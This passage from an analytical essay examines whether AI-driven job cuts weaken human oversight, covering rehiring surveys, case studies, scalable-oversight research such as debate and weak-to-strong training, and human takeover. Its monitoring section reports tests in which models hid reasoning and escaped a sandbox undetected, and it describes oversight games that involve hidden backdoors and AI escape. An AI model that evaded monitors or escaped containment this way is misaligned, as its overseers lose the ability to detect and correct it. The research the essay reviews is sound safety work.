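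Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the AI for most enquiries. Brown (2026), in *What You Lose in the Tunnel*, writes that after a year nobody knows whether this division of work is succeeding. Poor service can include wrong answers, but Siemiatkowski's comments don't show how often the assistant gave them.

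A third company, the software firm Syndio, rehired someone for a reason that had little to do with AI's performance. Syndio cut several jobs in May 2026 as it reorganised around AI. It also gave some of the remaining staff more responsibilities and a quota, and several of them resigned within months. In August it rehired a labour economist it had laid off. Maria Colacurcio, who runs Syndio, recounts this in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (2026). The firm lost institutional knowledge it wanted to keep, but she doesn't describe any AI error that followed.

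Surveys suggest that rehiring is common, but they give little information about the reasons. Brown cites a February 2026 survey by Careerminds, which sells support to employers making redundancies. It covered 600 human resources professionals whose companies had made redundancies in the previous year. Among companies whose cuts were led by AI, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles. Brown also reports that 54.6% said the cuts had not been worth making, because the technology "required more human oversight than originally anticipated".

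That answer is the most relevant to oversight, but it is ambiguous. "More human oversight" could mean correcting serious errors or handling customers whom a chatbot couldn't help. A firm might also find that it needs more oversight because its reviewers are catching many errors, which would be a sign that checking works. Human resources staff know how many people their company rehired, but may not know what went wrong in the work.

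Of all the companies in the survey, including those that cut jobs for reasons other than AI, 35.6% had already rehired for more than half of the roles they cut. Employers therefore often reverse redundancies that have nothing to do with AI. Rehiring would be a sign that AI failed only if employers reversed AI-led cuts more often than other cuts.

Robert Half, a staffing firm, found in April 2026 that three in ten employers had eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back, according to Colacurcio. The figure counts employers rather than jobs, so a company that restored one of 100 cut jobs could count the same as one that restored them all. Robert Half also earns money when companies hire.

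*Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner predicts companies will need to rehire 30% of the employees they replace with AI by 2029. The figure is a forecast, not a count of actual rehires, and Gartner sells advice to the executives it is warning. Even if the forecast is right, companies might rehire because demand has grown or because they need different skills.

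### An AI error before the editors left

In 2020 Microsoft decided to use AI to replace dozens of editors who selected stories for its news site, MSN. That June the software put a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock on an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall, her bandmate in Little Mix, and Thirlwall's experience of racism. Both women are mixed-race, and the mistake caused an outcry.

The editors had not yet left when the error happened, so their departure cannot explain it, although it resembles what critics of such cuts would predict. The Guardian reported that they could not stop the software from choosing a story and could only delete it afterwards. Microsoft had already taken away their authority to check stories before publication, so still employing them did not prevent the error. The software was also far simpler than today's models, so the case illustrates how a firm can disable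 a check better than it illustrates how often modern AI makes such mistakes.

### Deep cuts with less harm than expected

Twitter lost a much larger share of its staff before coding agents were in use. Elon Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the company had gone from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500. The site kept running, though many engineers had expected it to fail within weeks. It became less reliable for a time. NetBlocks, which monitors internet services, counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. The case suggests that an established system can keep running after losing most of its staff, though Twitter's remaining engineers did not have to review large amounts of AI-written code.

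More recently, Klarna's workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to 3,400 at the end of 2024, mainly because it did not replace people who left. Its business continued to grow, and the main harm its chief executive acknowledged was poorer customer service. Roytburg notes that Salesforce, a business software company, also cut 4,000 support jobs, and that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it needed fewer people.

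However, financial results and working websites are only partial evidence of safety. A customer who receives a wrong refund may never notice, and a security flaw may stay hidden for years. Determining whether Klarna or Salesforce lost any oversight would require comparing how many errors reached customers before and after the cuts.

### What would establish the cause

A firm with many software teams could make a better comparison using its own records. Suppose AI doubles the output of two groups of teams from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000, but only one group loses reviewers. The table gives hypothetical numbers of serious AI errors that reach customers.

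| Teams | Errors per 1,000 changes before | Errors per 1,000 changes after | Total errors per month before | Total errors per month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their reviewers | 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Lost reviewers | 4 | 9 | 4 | 18 |

The effect of the job cuts on the error rate is the difference between the two increases:

(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 errors per 1,000 changes

The teams that lost reviewers have 14 more errors a month than before the cuts. Judging by the teams that kept their reviewers, eight of those would have happened anyway, and the cuts account for the other six.

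This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That may be false if managers cut reviewers from the teams with the safest work or the weakest performance. A fairer comparison would use departures that have little to do with a team's work, such as those caused by an office closing in one city. The study of Danish nursing homes was persuasive for a similar reason, since a national leave policy had caused the nurses' absence.

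Counting errors is also harder after a cut, because the people who would have found and reported them may be among those who left. Reported incidents could then fall even as actual errors rise. A firm could avoid this problem by planting harmless errors in proposed changes before and after the cut, and removing those that reviewers miss so that they never reach the live code. If reviewers caught 60% of the planted errors before the cut and 40% after, while teams without cuts stayed at 60%, the firm would have good evidence of lost oversight even if no customer had been harmed.

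Serious outages may be too rare for a comparison between teams. Investigators could instead compare changes that caused incidents with similar changes that did not. Suppose the usual reviewer of the affected files had left the company in 16 of 40 incidents, but in only 32 of 160 harmless changes to the same systems in the same weeks. The odds that the reviewer had left would be:

- for incidents, 16 to 24, or 0.67
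- for harmless changes, 32 to 128, or 0.25

The odds are therefore about 2.7 times as high for the incidents. To tie this result to AI, investigators would have to record whether an AI wrote each change or advised the engineer, and compare only changes with similar AI involvement. They would also need to know why each reviewer left, because if a reviewer resigned over a system that was already failing, the departure would look like the cause of the failure.

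Amazon probably has much of this information in its code reviews, staff records and incident reports. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company confirmed another round of job cuts in December 2026, affecting fewer than 1,000 people in units including Kindle and human resources. If Amazon recorded who had been checking which systems before each round, its next investigation could establish whether a missing reviewer mattered.

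## What does research on scalable oversight assume about people?

If AI output grows faster than the number of people who can check it, each person has to oversee more of it. Research on scalable oversight aims to make that possible by developing methods for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), gives two reasons for this research. Having people evaluate an AI system frequently is expensive, and some of its output, such as a complex program or a summary of a whole book, is hard for them to evaluate at all.

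All of these methods still need people and make assumptions about their competence (whether they can judge correctly), quantity (how many people and hours the method needs) and authority (whether anyone can act on the result). A job cut always reduces the number of people, but it reduces competence or authority only if the people who leave had them.

### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than either of them judges which is right. The judge doesn't have to check a whole answer, because each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

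Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the running total at the halfway point. If the totals match, the dispute starts in the second half. Otherwise, it starts in the first. Each further question halves the disputed part, so after 20 questions only one step is left, which the judge can check with a pocket calculator.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei used computational complexity theory to describe how far debate could extend what a judge can check. A judge with limited computing power who checks a single AI's answer can handle problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With ideal debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

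This result assumes that both debaters argue as well as possible and that the judge gets the last step right. Real arguments are also harder to split into steps than a calculation is. A dishonest debater may present a long argument in which every part looks plausible and the flaw is too hard for the honest debater to find. The judge then sees a detailed case from one side and an opponent who can't say what is wrong with it.

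Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have tried to solve this problem. Their *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that an honest AI can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent uses vastly more. In their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an AI called the prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and a second AI, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover must then challenge one of those estimates, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. The estimator only has to give estimates that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it does not need to find the hidden flaw. The proof requires that small errors in the estimates do not change the overall answer.

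These proofs reduce how much a judge has to decide, but the judge still has to decide the rest correctly. In the payments example, a debate about a fee might narrow to whether the partner bank allows rounding up. If nobody still at the firm knows, the judge will have to guess, however well the debate is conducted.

Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found that reading one argument for each of two answers did not make people more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported better results from longer debates, in which people argued over questions about a story that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who had to defend a wrong answer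 half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), human judges used debates between AIs to answer questions about a story. They got 88% right, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

In both of the later studies, debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The judges did not know the subject, but they could check the arguments against a reliable record. A firm with good documents could give its judges the same help, but debaters could not quote a rule that nobody had written down.

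Judges also bring their own opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19, but it helped those with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics.

### Splitting up the task and criticising the answer

Another approach is to divide a task that is too big to check into pieces small enough to check. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a version of this, called iterated amplification, in 2018. For example, an AI can summarise a book by summarising each section and then summarising the summaries. A person can then check any one summary against the short text it was made from, without reading the whole book.

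The work suits people with little time, but a long task gives them many chances to make mistakes. If a result depends on 20 pieces and a checker judges each correctly 95% of the time, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, assuming the mistakes are independent. At 99% per piece, it is about 82%.

Someone must also notice if a piece is missing. If an AI divides the fee change into questions about arithmetic, currency and test results, a junior engineer might correctly approve every answer without asking whether any bank has its own rule. So the person who decides how to split the task needs broader knowledge than the people who check the pieces.

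AI can also criticise an answer so that a person knows where to look. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they saw criticisms written by a model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested the idea on code. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so the people's main contribution was to reject false criticisms.

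That is useful work, but it requires someone who can tell a real fault from an invented one. A reviewer who doesn't know the system may dismiss all the criticisms, or accept them all and waste colleagues' time.

### Sandwiching and the need for experts

Researchers can test these methods in an experiment known as sandwiching. They choose a task on which the AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants work with the AI, and the researchers compare their results with the experts' answers.

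In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had participants answer exam questions and questions about long texts while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did better than either the assistant alone or people working without it. This suggests that non-experts can get useful knowledge from an AI they shouldn't fully trust.

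A firm would need the experts even though they do not take part in the oversight itself. Without their answers, it couldn't tell whether its non-experts were reaching the truth or had merely come to agree with the AI. Bowman and colleagues could use questions with known answers, but a firm testing how well its staff oversee decisions about its own customers would need someone who knows the right decisions.

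It wouldn't need many such people. To estimate an accuracy of about p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a test needs roughly this many cases:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within five percentage points takes about 246 cases. If an expert needs half an hour to settle each one, the test would take 123 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. The firm would have to repeat some of the work whenever its rules or the AI changed. One remaining expert might therefore be enough to test a large operation, but 20 generalists could not replace that person.

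Sandwiching also stops working once the AI knows more than every expert. Researchers hope that methods that help laypeople supervise today's AI will also help experts supervise future systems, but no sandwiching experiment can confirm that directly.

### Training a strong AI on weak labels

Burns and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, asked whether a strong AI could learn from a supervisor that makes many mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small model stood in for human supervisors and labelled examples that the researchers then used to train a much larger one. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

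share of gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model could score 90% when trained on correct labels, a strong model that scores 81% when trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered 70% of the gap. On language tasks, training GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 often brought it close to GPT-3.5's performance. The method recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

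The strong model can outperform its supervisor because it already has relevant knowledge, and the labels only need to show which task to apply it to. But this works only if the labels contain enough information to identify the task. Suppose junior staff label 1,000 insurance claims as valid or invalid and get 200 wrong. If the errors are scattered, a model that learns the general rule will correctly disagree with many of the wrong labels. If all 200 are invalid water-damage claims that staff marked as valid, the model may learn that every water-damage claim is valid. It would then match the labels perfectly and mislabel new invalid water-damage claims in the same way.

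So the labellers can be fairly inaccurate, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. That is harder to ensure after a job cut if the people who remain have similar training, or if they all learned the rules from the same AI. Burns and colleagues could measure the recovery only because they had the correct answers, so this method also needs a trustworthy standard.

### How success falls as AI gets stronger

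Most of this research examines whether a method works at all. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed as the AI became more capable than its overseer. AI models played four games in which an overseer tried to catch or stop an opponent, and no people served as overseers.

They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

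P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

| Opponent's lead in rating for that game | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |

A model's general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate relationship between the two for each game. They then predicted how often oversight would succeed against an AI with a 400-point lead over its overseer in general ability.

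| Game | What the overseer had to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters was right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the one player secretly working against it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work far better than the other games, but a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time, so debate adds almost nothing at that gap. A random player almost never wins the other games. The predictions assume that the fitted trends continue without levelling off, and the games are much simpler than real work. For instance, the hidden functions in the programs would often have been obvious to a person.

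These figures already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With three steps at 90% each, it is about 73%. If the first falls to 60% and the others stay at 90%, the total falls to about 49%. People would have to vouch for the first AI, so poor human judgement would lower the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

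The games also differed in how much a better overseer helped. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often, which supports investing in the judge. In the code game, extra ability helped the opponent much more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models were better at producing a hidden function that worked. Their working functions were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

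Engels and colleagues also assume a minimum level of ability below which an overseer isn't useful. If domain knowledge has a similar threshold, one specialist above it may oversee better than several generalists below it. Their experiments don't test this, because they varied the overseers' general ability but not their knowledge of a particular firm.

A small risk of failure can add up if a company takes it often. Suppose each use of nested oversight carries a 2% chance of permanently losing control. The chance that the company is still in control after k uses is 0.98^k, which falls to about half after 34 uses. A company that trained new models more often would reach that point sooner, regardless of the size of its staff.

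### Do job cuts break these methods?

Scalable oversight methods are designed to reduce the human effort that oversight takes, so they may still work with fewer people. The hypothetical team of ten engineers could review 120 changes a week at 40 minutes each. If judging a debate took only 15 minutes and was just as reliable, four of them could handle 128.

The result depends much more on which four remain. The table shows what each method needs from people.

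| Method | Judgement it relies on | Amount of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Settling the last point in dispute | One decision per debate |
| Task splitting | Noticing a missing piece, and checking the others | Many small checks |
| AI critique | Telling real faults from invented ones | One decision per criticism |
| Sandwiching | Knowing the right answers | A few hundred expert answers per test |
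| Weak-to-strong training | Labelling without shared blind spots | Enough labels to train on |

Cuts to general reviewers mostly affect the last column, and these methods can compensate for that, at least in principle. Losing a specialist affects the middle column, where the methods help much less. Debate can save a specialist's time by limiting their work to the questions only they can answer, but the specialist still has to answer them.

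Fewer people can also mean less independent judgement. If the remaining staff learned how a system works by asking an AI, they may share its mistakes when they judge a debate between copies of that AI. A person who built the system, or who negotiated with the bank, has knowledge that didn't come from the AI.

None of these methods gives judges authority, so a judge may correctly decide that a change is unsafe and still have no power to delay it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues similarly that AI systems monitoring other AI can identify a problem without preventing it, and that they are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch. It also argues that agents already work too fast and produce too much for the person legally responsible for them to keep up, and cites Zhu and colleagues, who find the problem worst where work is easy to do but hard to verify.

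### Oversight inside AI companies

Companies that develop AI especially need these methods, because they use AI to help build its successors. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI research team could get results that rely on mathematics its members don't understand, and that faster progress would make each decision more consequential. If a company needed far fewer researchers, a handful of people could also decide whether to build a dangerous capability, with few colleagues to object.

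Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. They tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check and to keep design decisions that depended on knowledge of the organisation.

The study describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by using Claude. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely for the tasks than about being unable to do them alone. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that an inexperienced person might not have recognised as a problem. Others were relaxed, including one who said they were losing skills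 they no longer needed and could recover if necessary.

People also intervened less often. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages in a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. That could mean people supervised less closely or that a better model needed fewer corrections. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to answer. The models were also much weaker than those Anthropic uses now.

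Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled.

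Anthropic's staff therefore rely on tools that show what agents are doing, and they read only some of the output. They spend about 22% of their time managing agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. In a 40-hour week, that is 8.8 hours for 240 hours of agent work, or about two minutes of management per agent-hour. Agents may need no attention for many of those hours, such as when they are running tests. But relying on people can also delay the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input.

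*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that staff deleted or reverted agents' code about as often as code written by people, so it doesn't show that quality has suffered. But reverts count only the errors that somebody noticed, and the researchers note that engineers did not adopt agents at random. Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the report's framing and the motives behind it, since it came out shortly before an expected stock-market listing.

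Anthropic's workforce roughly tripled in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. So the shortage of human attention there comes from the growth in agents' work, not from job cuts. The same happened at the software company where review coverage fell even though the number of reviewers rose. The share of junior employees among Anthropic's new technical hires did fall, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and about a third of machine-learning managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise in a field. Those qualities may not be enough to judge an AI's research without the expertise.

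Claude writes about 90% of the code in Claude Code, and the product's team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Few programmers have ever understood all of a large program, but in the past whoever wrote a part usually understood it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team uses several layers of automated checks and AI review, and asks for human approval depending on the risk. This saves human time but makes the decision about what counts as risky more important.

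People may also be handing over more than code. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If people no longer direct a quarter of a research team's work, the size of the team is a poor measure of oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record how researchers divide their time and check past work for AI errors that human reviewers missed. Little such data existed when they wrote in early 2026.

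### When the AI becomes harder to monitor

People can't watch every agent, so companies often have one AI monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. When the monitor raises an alert, people investigate what happened and decide how to respond. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says an agent is monitorable to the extent that such monitors can catch it doing something undesirable.

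In May 2026 AISI drew on 25 interviews with experts for a report on how oversight might weaken (introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By October it was warning that risks were appearing earlier, during AI development itself, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). AISI's tests of new models then supported some of the concern. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

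One such property is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. It solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

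AISI also asked models to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

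AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that these changes make oversight more important, because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

If an agent's written reasoning no longer explains what it did, oversight weakens even at a company that keeps all its staff, because they have less evidence to work with. An investigator has to reconstruct events from the agent's actions, which takes longer and requires someone who knows the system well. The company could therefore need more expert time for each incident just as its agents are doing more of the work.

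## Could people take over if the AI had to be switched off?

If an AI system starts doing damage, a firm first has to stop it. Someone with the right permissions may be able to do that in seconds, and some laws require firms to make a shutdown possible. The firm then has to decide what happens to the work the AI was doing. In a human takeover, people resume that work or take back control of a system the AI was running.

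How quickly people would need to take over depends on the work the AI does. If the payments company in the earlier example switched off its coding agents, its software would keep running, and customers might notice only that new features arrived later. If it switched off an AI that screens payments for fraud, payments would pile up within minutes. Staff would have to check them by hand, let them through unchecked or make customers wait for their money.

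Stopping an AI also leaves its past decisions in place. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. People who take over from a faulty system may have to correct its old decisions while they make new ones.

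A takeover depends on six things:

- Someone notices the failure in time.
- Someone has the authority to stop the system and is willing to use it.
- Enough people are available for the work that cannot wait.
- Those people can still do the work, and know what state it is in.
- They have tools that work without the AI, such as forms, spreadsheets and access to accounts.
- They can read the records of what the AI had done, even when it is off.

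Gaube and colleagues treat a handover from AI to people as the least demanding form of effective oversight, since people step in only when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. But they add that people must understand the situation well enough to take control safely. Job cuts most directly reduce the number of people who could take over and their skill. A firm can also lose its manual tools without cutting any jobs, because few firms maintain a procedure that nobody uses.

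### Hard cases and little practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, makes the classic argument about people taking over from machines. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who is also expected to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

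An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner after taking over. If a reading looks wrong, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was clumsy. People usually take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal and a lighter workload.

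Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge describes how people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that. An insurance clerk who inherits 50 half-finished claims from an AI has a similar problem, even if the clerk knows the rules well.

Early automated plants could rely on staff who had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have the fewest chances to intervene.

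Bainbridge drew on earlier studies but did not measure how takeovers went. The argument is strongest where people must react within seconds or minutes, whereas office staff often have hours or days and can look things up. The colonoscopy studies also have conflicting results on whether experienced doctors lose skill at all. An accounting firm in Finland is a closer comparison to office work.

### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

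*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) follow the same firm, which has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps accounts for other companies. One of its programs calculated how much value clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lost each year. This is complicated because the figure in a company's accounts can differ from the one on its tax return, and someone has to keep track of the difference.

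The firm used the program from 2008 to 2015 according to the later article, or for more than a decade according to the earlier one. It worked so well that one experienced accountant said "you didn't have to think about anything at all". When the tax agency asked questions, another accountant copied the answers from the program's output. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping colleagues up to date on the rules, but it didn't test the others' knowledge or require them to attend outside training.

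In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system, so that everyone would use the same software. The accountants then had to do much of the work in Excel. They had struggled to say which functions the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one did. The employee responsible for the rules disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why figures did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, which the old program had done automatically. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker, who traced the errors and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

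The staff then relearned the work. They studied tax law, the old program's manual and past client records they could still view in the program, and worked backwards from its results to reconstruct the calculations in Excel. Managers arranged workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

So people did recover, but it took many months and help from outside experts. If the program's maker had suffered a failure that affected all its customers, those experts might have been too busy to come. The firm had also planned the change, whereas an emergency would come with little or no notice. And its first attempt at manual work seemed to succeed until other people noticed the errors, so even if staff keep producing reports after a takeover, the reports may be wrong.

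The evidence is limited. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found only three people who had used both systems, and relied on their own accounts of their skills rather than tests. One had never learned the manual method, because she had not done this kind of accounting before the program arrived. The program followed fixed rules and was much simpler than current AI. The firm had no round of layoffs, though its position became considerably worse when a single expert left.

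### Norsk Hydro's return to manual work

People can sometimes take over much faster. On 19 March 2019, criminals used ransomware to encrypt files at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, and demanded money to unlock them. The company refused to pay. Staff used pen and paper and ran some production lines by hand while it restored its systems from backups.

A week later, Hydro reported that most of its aluminium-shaping businesses were producing at 70% to 80% of normal. The one that makes building components, such as window and façade systems, was almost at a standstill. Manual work therefore kept much of the company going but didn't suit every part of it. The BBC put the cost of the attack at £45 million.

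The BBC also reported that retired workers had returned to some plants to help colleagues run things the old way. The BBC didn't say how many came back or how much production depended on them. Hydro still had its workforce, and many of those people handled the machines every day.

The attack disabled computers at a company that had not handed most of its work to an AI. A firm that had cut 80% of its staff would have fewer people to do the work with pen and paper. The supply of retired workers who know how to do the work manually also runs out. Twenty years after a firm automates a task, its recent retirees may never have done it by hand.

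### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, too many of Waymo's robotaxis needed brief human help at once. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights were dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

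In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) gave the times at which the problem developed.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights were already dark, but the cars had no notable difficulty |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and replies slowed |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service |
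| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still off |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Not every stop was at a dark light. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

Someone had to retrieve the others. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such cases, and says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, with a 53-minute wait on one of them, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

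Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars sent requests for help in uncertain situations, as designed, but Waymo had not arranged for enough people to answer them.

Two months later, Waymo (2026) said it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough on a normal day. Suppose, using invented request rates, that 2,400 cars are on the road and each makes one request an hour, which takes an agent a minute. The requests would keep 40 agents busy. If a blackout then causes 800 of those cars to make a request every ten minutes, they would need 80 agents and the other 1,600 cars about 27, for a total of 107, well over the 70 on duty. A staffing level based on average demand can therefore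 fail when one event affects many machines.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. SFCTA reports that the company gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to handle the most important problems first. Waymo told a city hearing that it would also keep a line open to the city during large events. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in many more staff in an emergency, but the company would not say when it would increase its capacity.

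The software changes mainly reduce how often the cars need human help. If the cars handle dark junctions well, that is a better solution than paying hundreds of agents to wait for the next blackout. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. The case shows that a team can run out of capacity within hours even when each person only has to make a quick decision. It doesn't show the effect of job cuts, because there is no sign that Waymo had reduced its remote staff.

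### How much could a smaller team do by hand?

A firm that has cut staff may have to take over whole tasks rather than answer brief questions. Suppose 100 people once handled 100 cases a day. The firm then adopts AI, cuts the team to 20 and triples the volume to 300 cases. If the AI goes down, the share of work the team can do by hand is:

share = (staff ÷ original staff) × (speed ÷ original speed) ÷ (volume ÷ original volume)

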